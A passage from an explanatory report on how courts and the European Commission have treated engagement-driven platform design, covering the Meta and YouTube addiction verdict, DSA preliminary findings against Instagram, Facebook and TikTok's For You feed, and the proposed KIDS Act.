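Courts and regulators have also considered whether companies are responsible for harm from designs that increase use. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). She said she had become addicted as a child. The verdict was for $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

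Jurors in this trial saw Instagram's projections of daily use. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta and YouTube had both appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The verdict concerns harm to one person from the design of whole services, so it doesn't establish how ranking by engagement affects users in general. It is also consistent with the small average effects in the deactivation study, because a platform can severely affect a few people while having little effect on most.

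### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In July 2026, it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook broke this law through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

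Notifications raise one of the four factors, visits per user, while autoplay and infinite scroll raise another, items per visit. The Commission said that constantly showing new content contributes to compulsive use, and that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". It didn't specify which signals Meta should use instead.

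The finding is not a final decision, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls its legal basis contestable.

The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November 2026 deals more directly with the reward. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the For You feed recommends similar content. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. In the full press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), it objects that the system treats watching or liking such videos as "positive signs of interest".

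Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists the case addressed a business model built mainly on engagement. Investigators examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while and that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective.

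TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. But in its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts part of the Commission's account. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges in the report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

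TikTok rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium. As evidence, it cites removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these figures can't show whether the safeguards work, because the safeguards are meant to limit repetition of videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the controls change the feed.

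The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. This would help someone who lingers on upsetting videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for someone who asks for weight-loss videos and is harmed by seeing hundreds. The Commission also lists likes among the signals that lead people into rabbit holes, even though a like is more deliberate than a few extra seconds of viewing.

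A proposed European law, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a feed that added a small term for predicted survey answers might comply, even if engagement still almost entirely determined the ranking.
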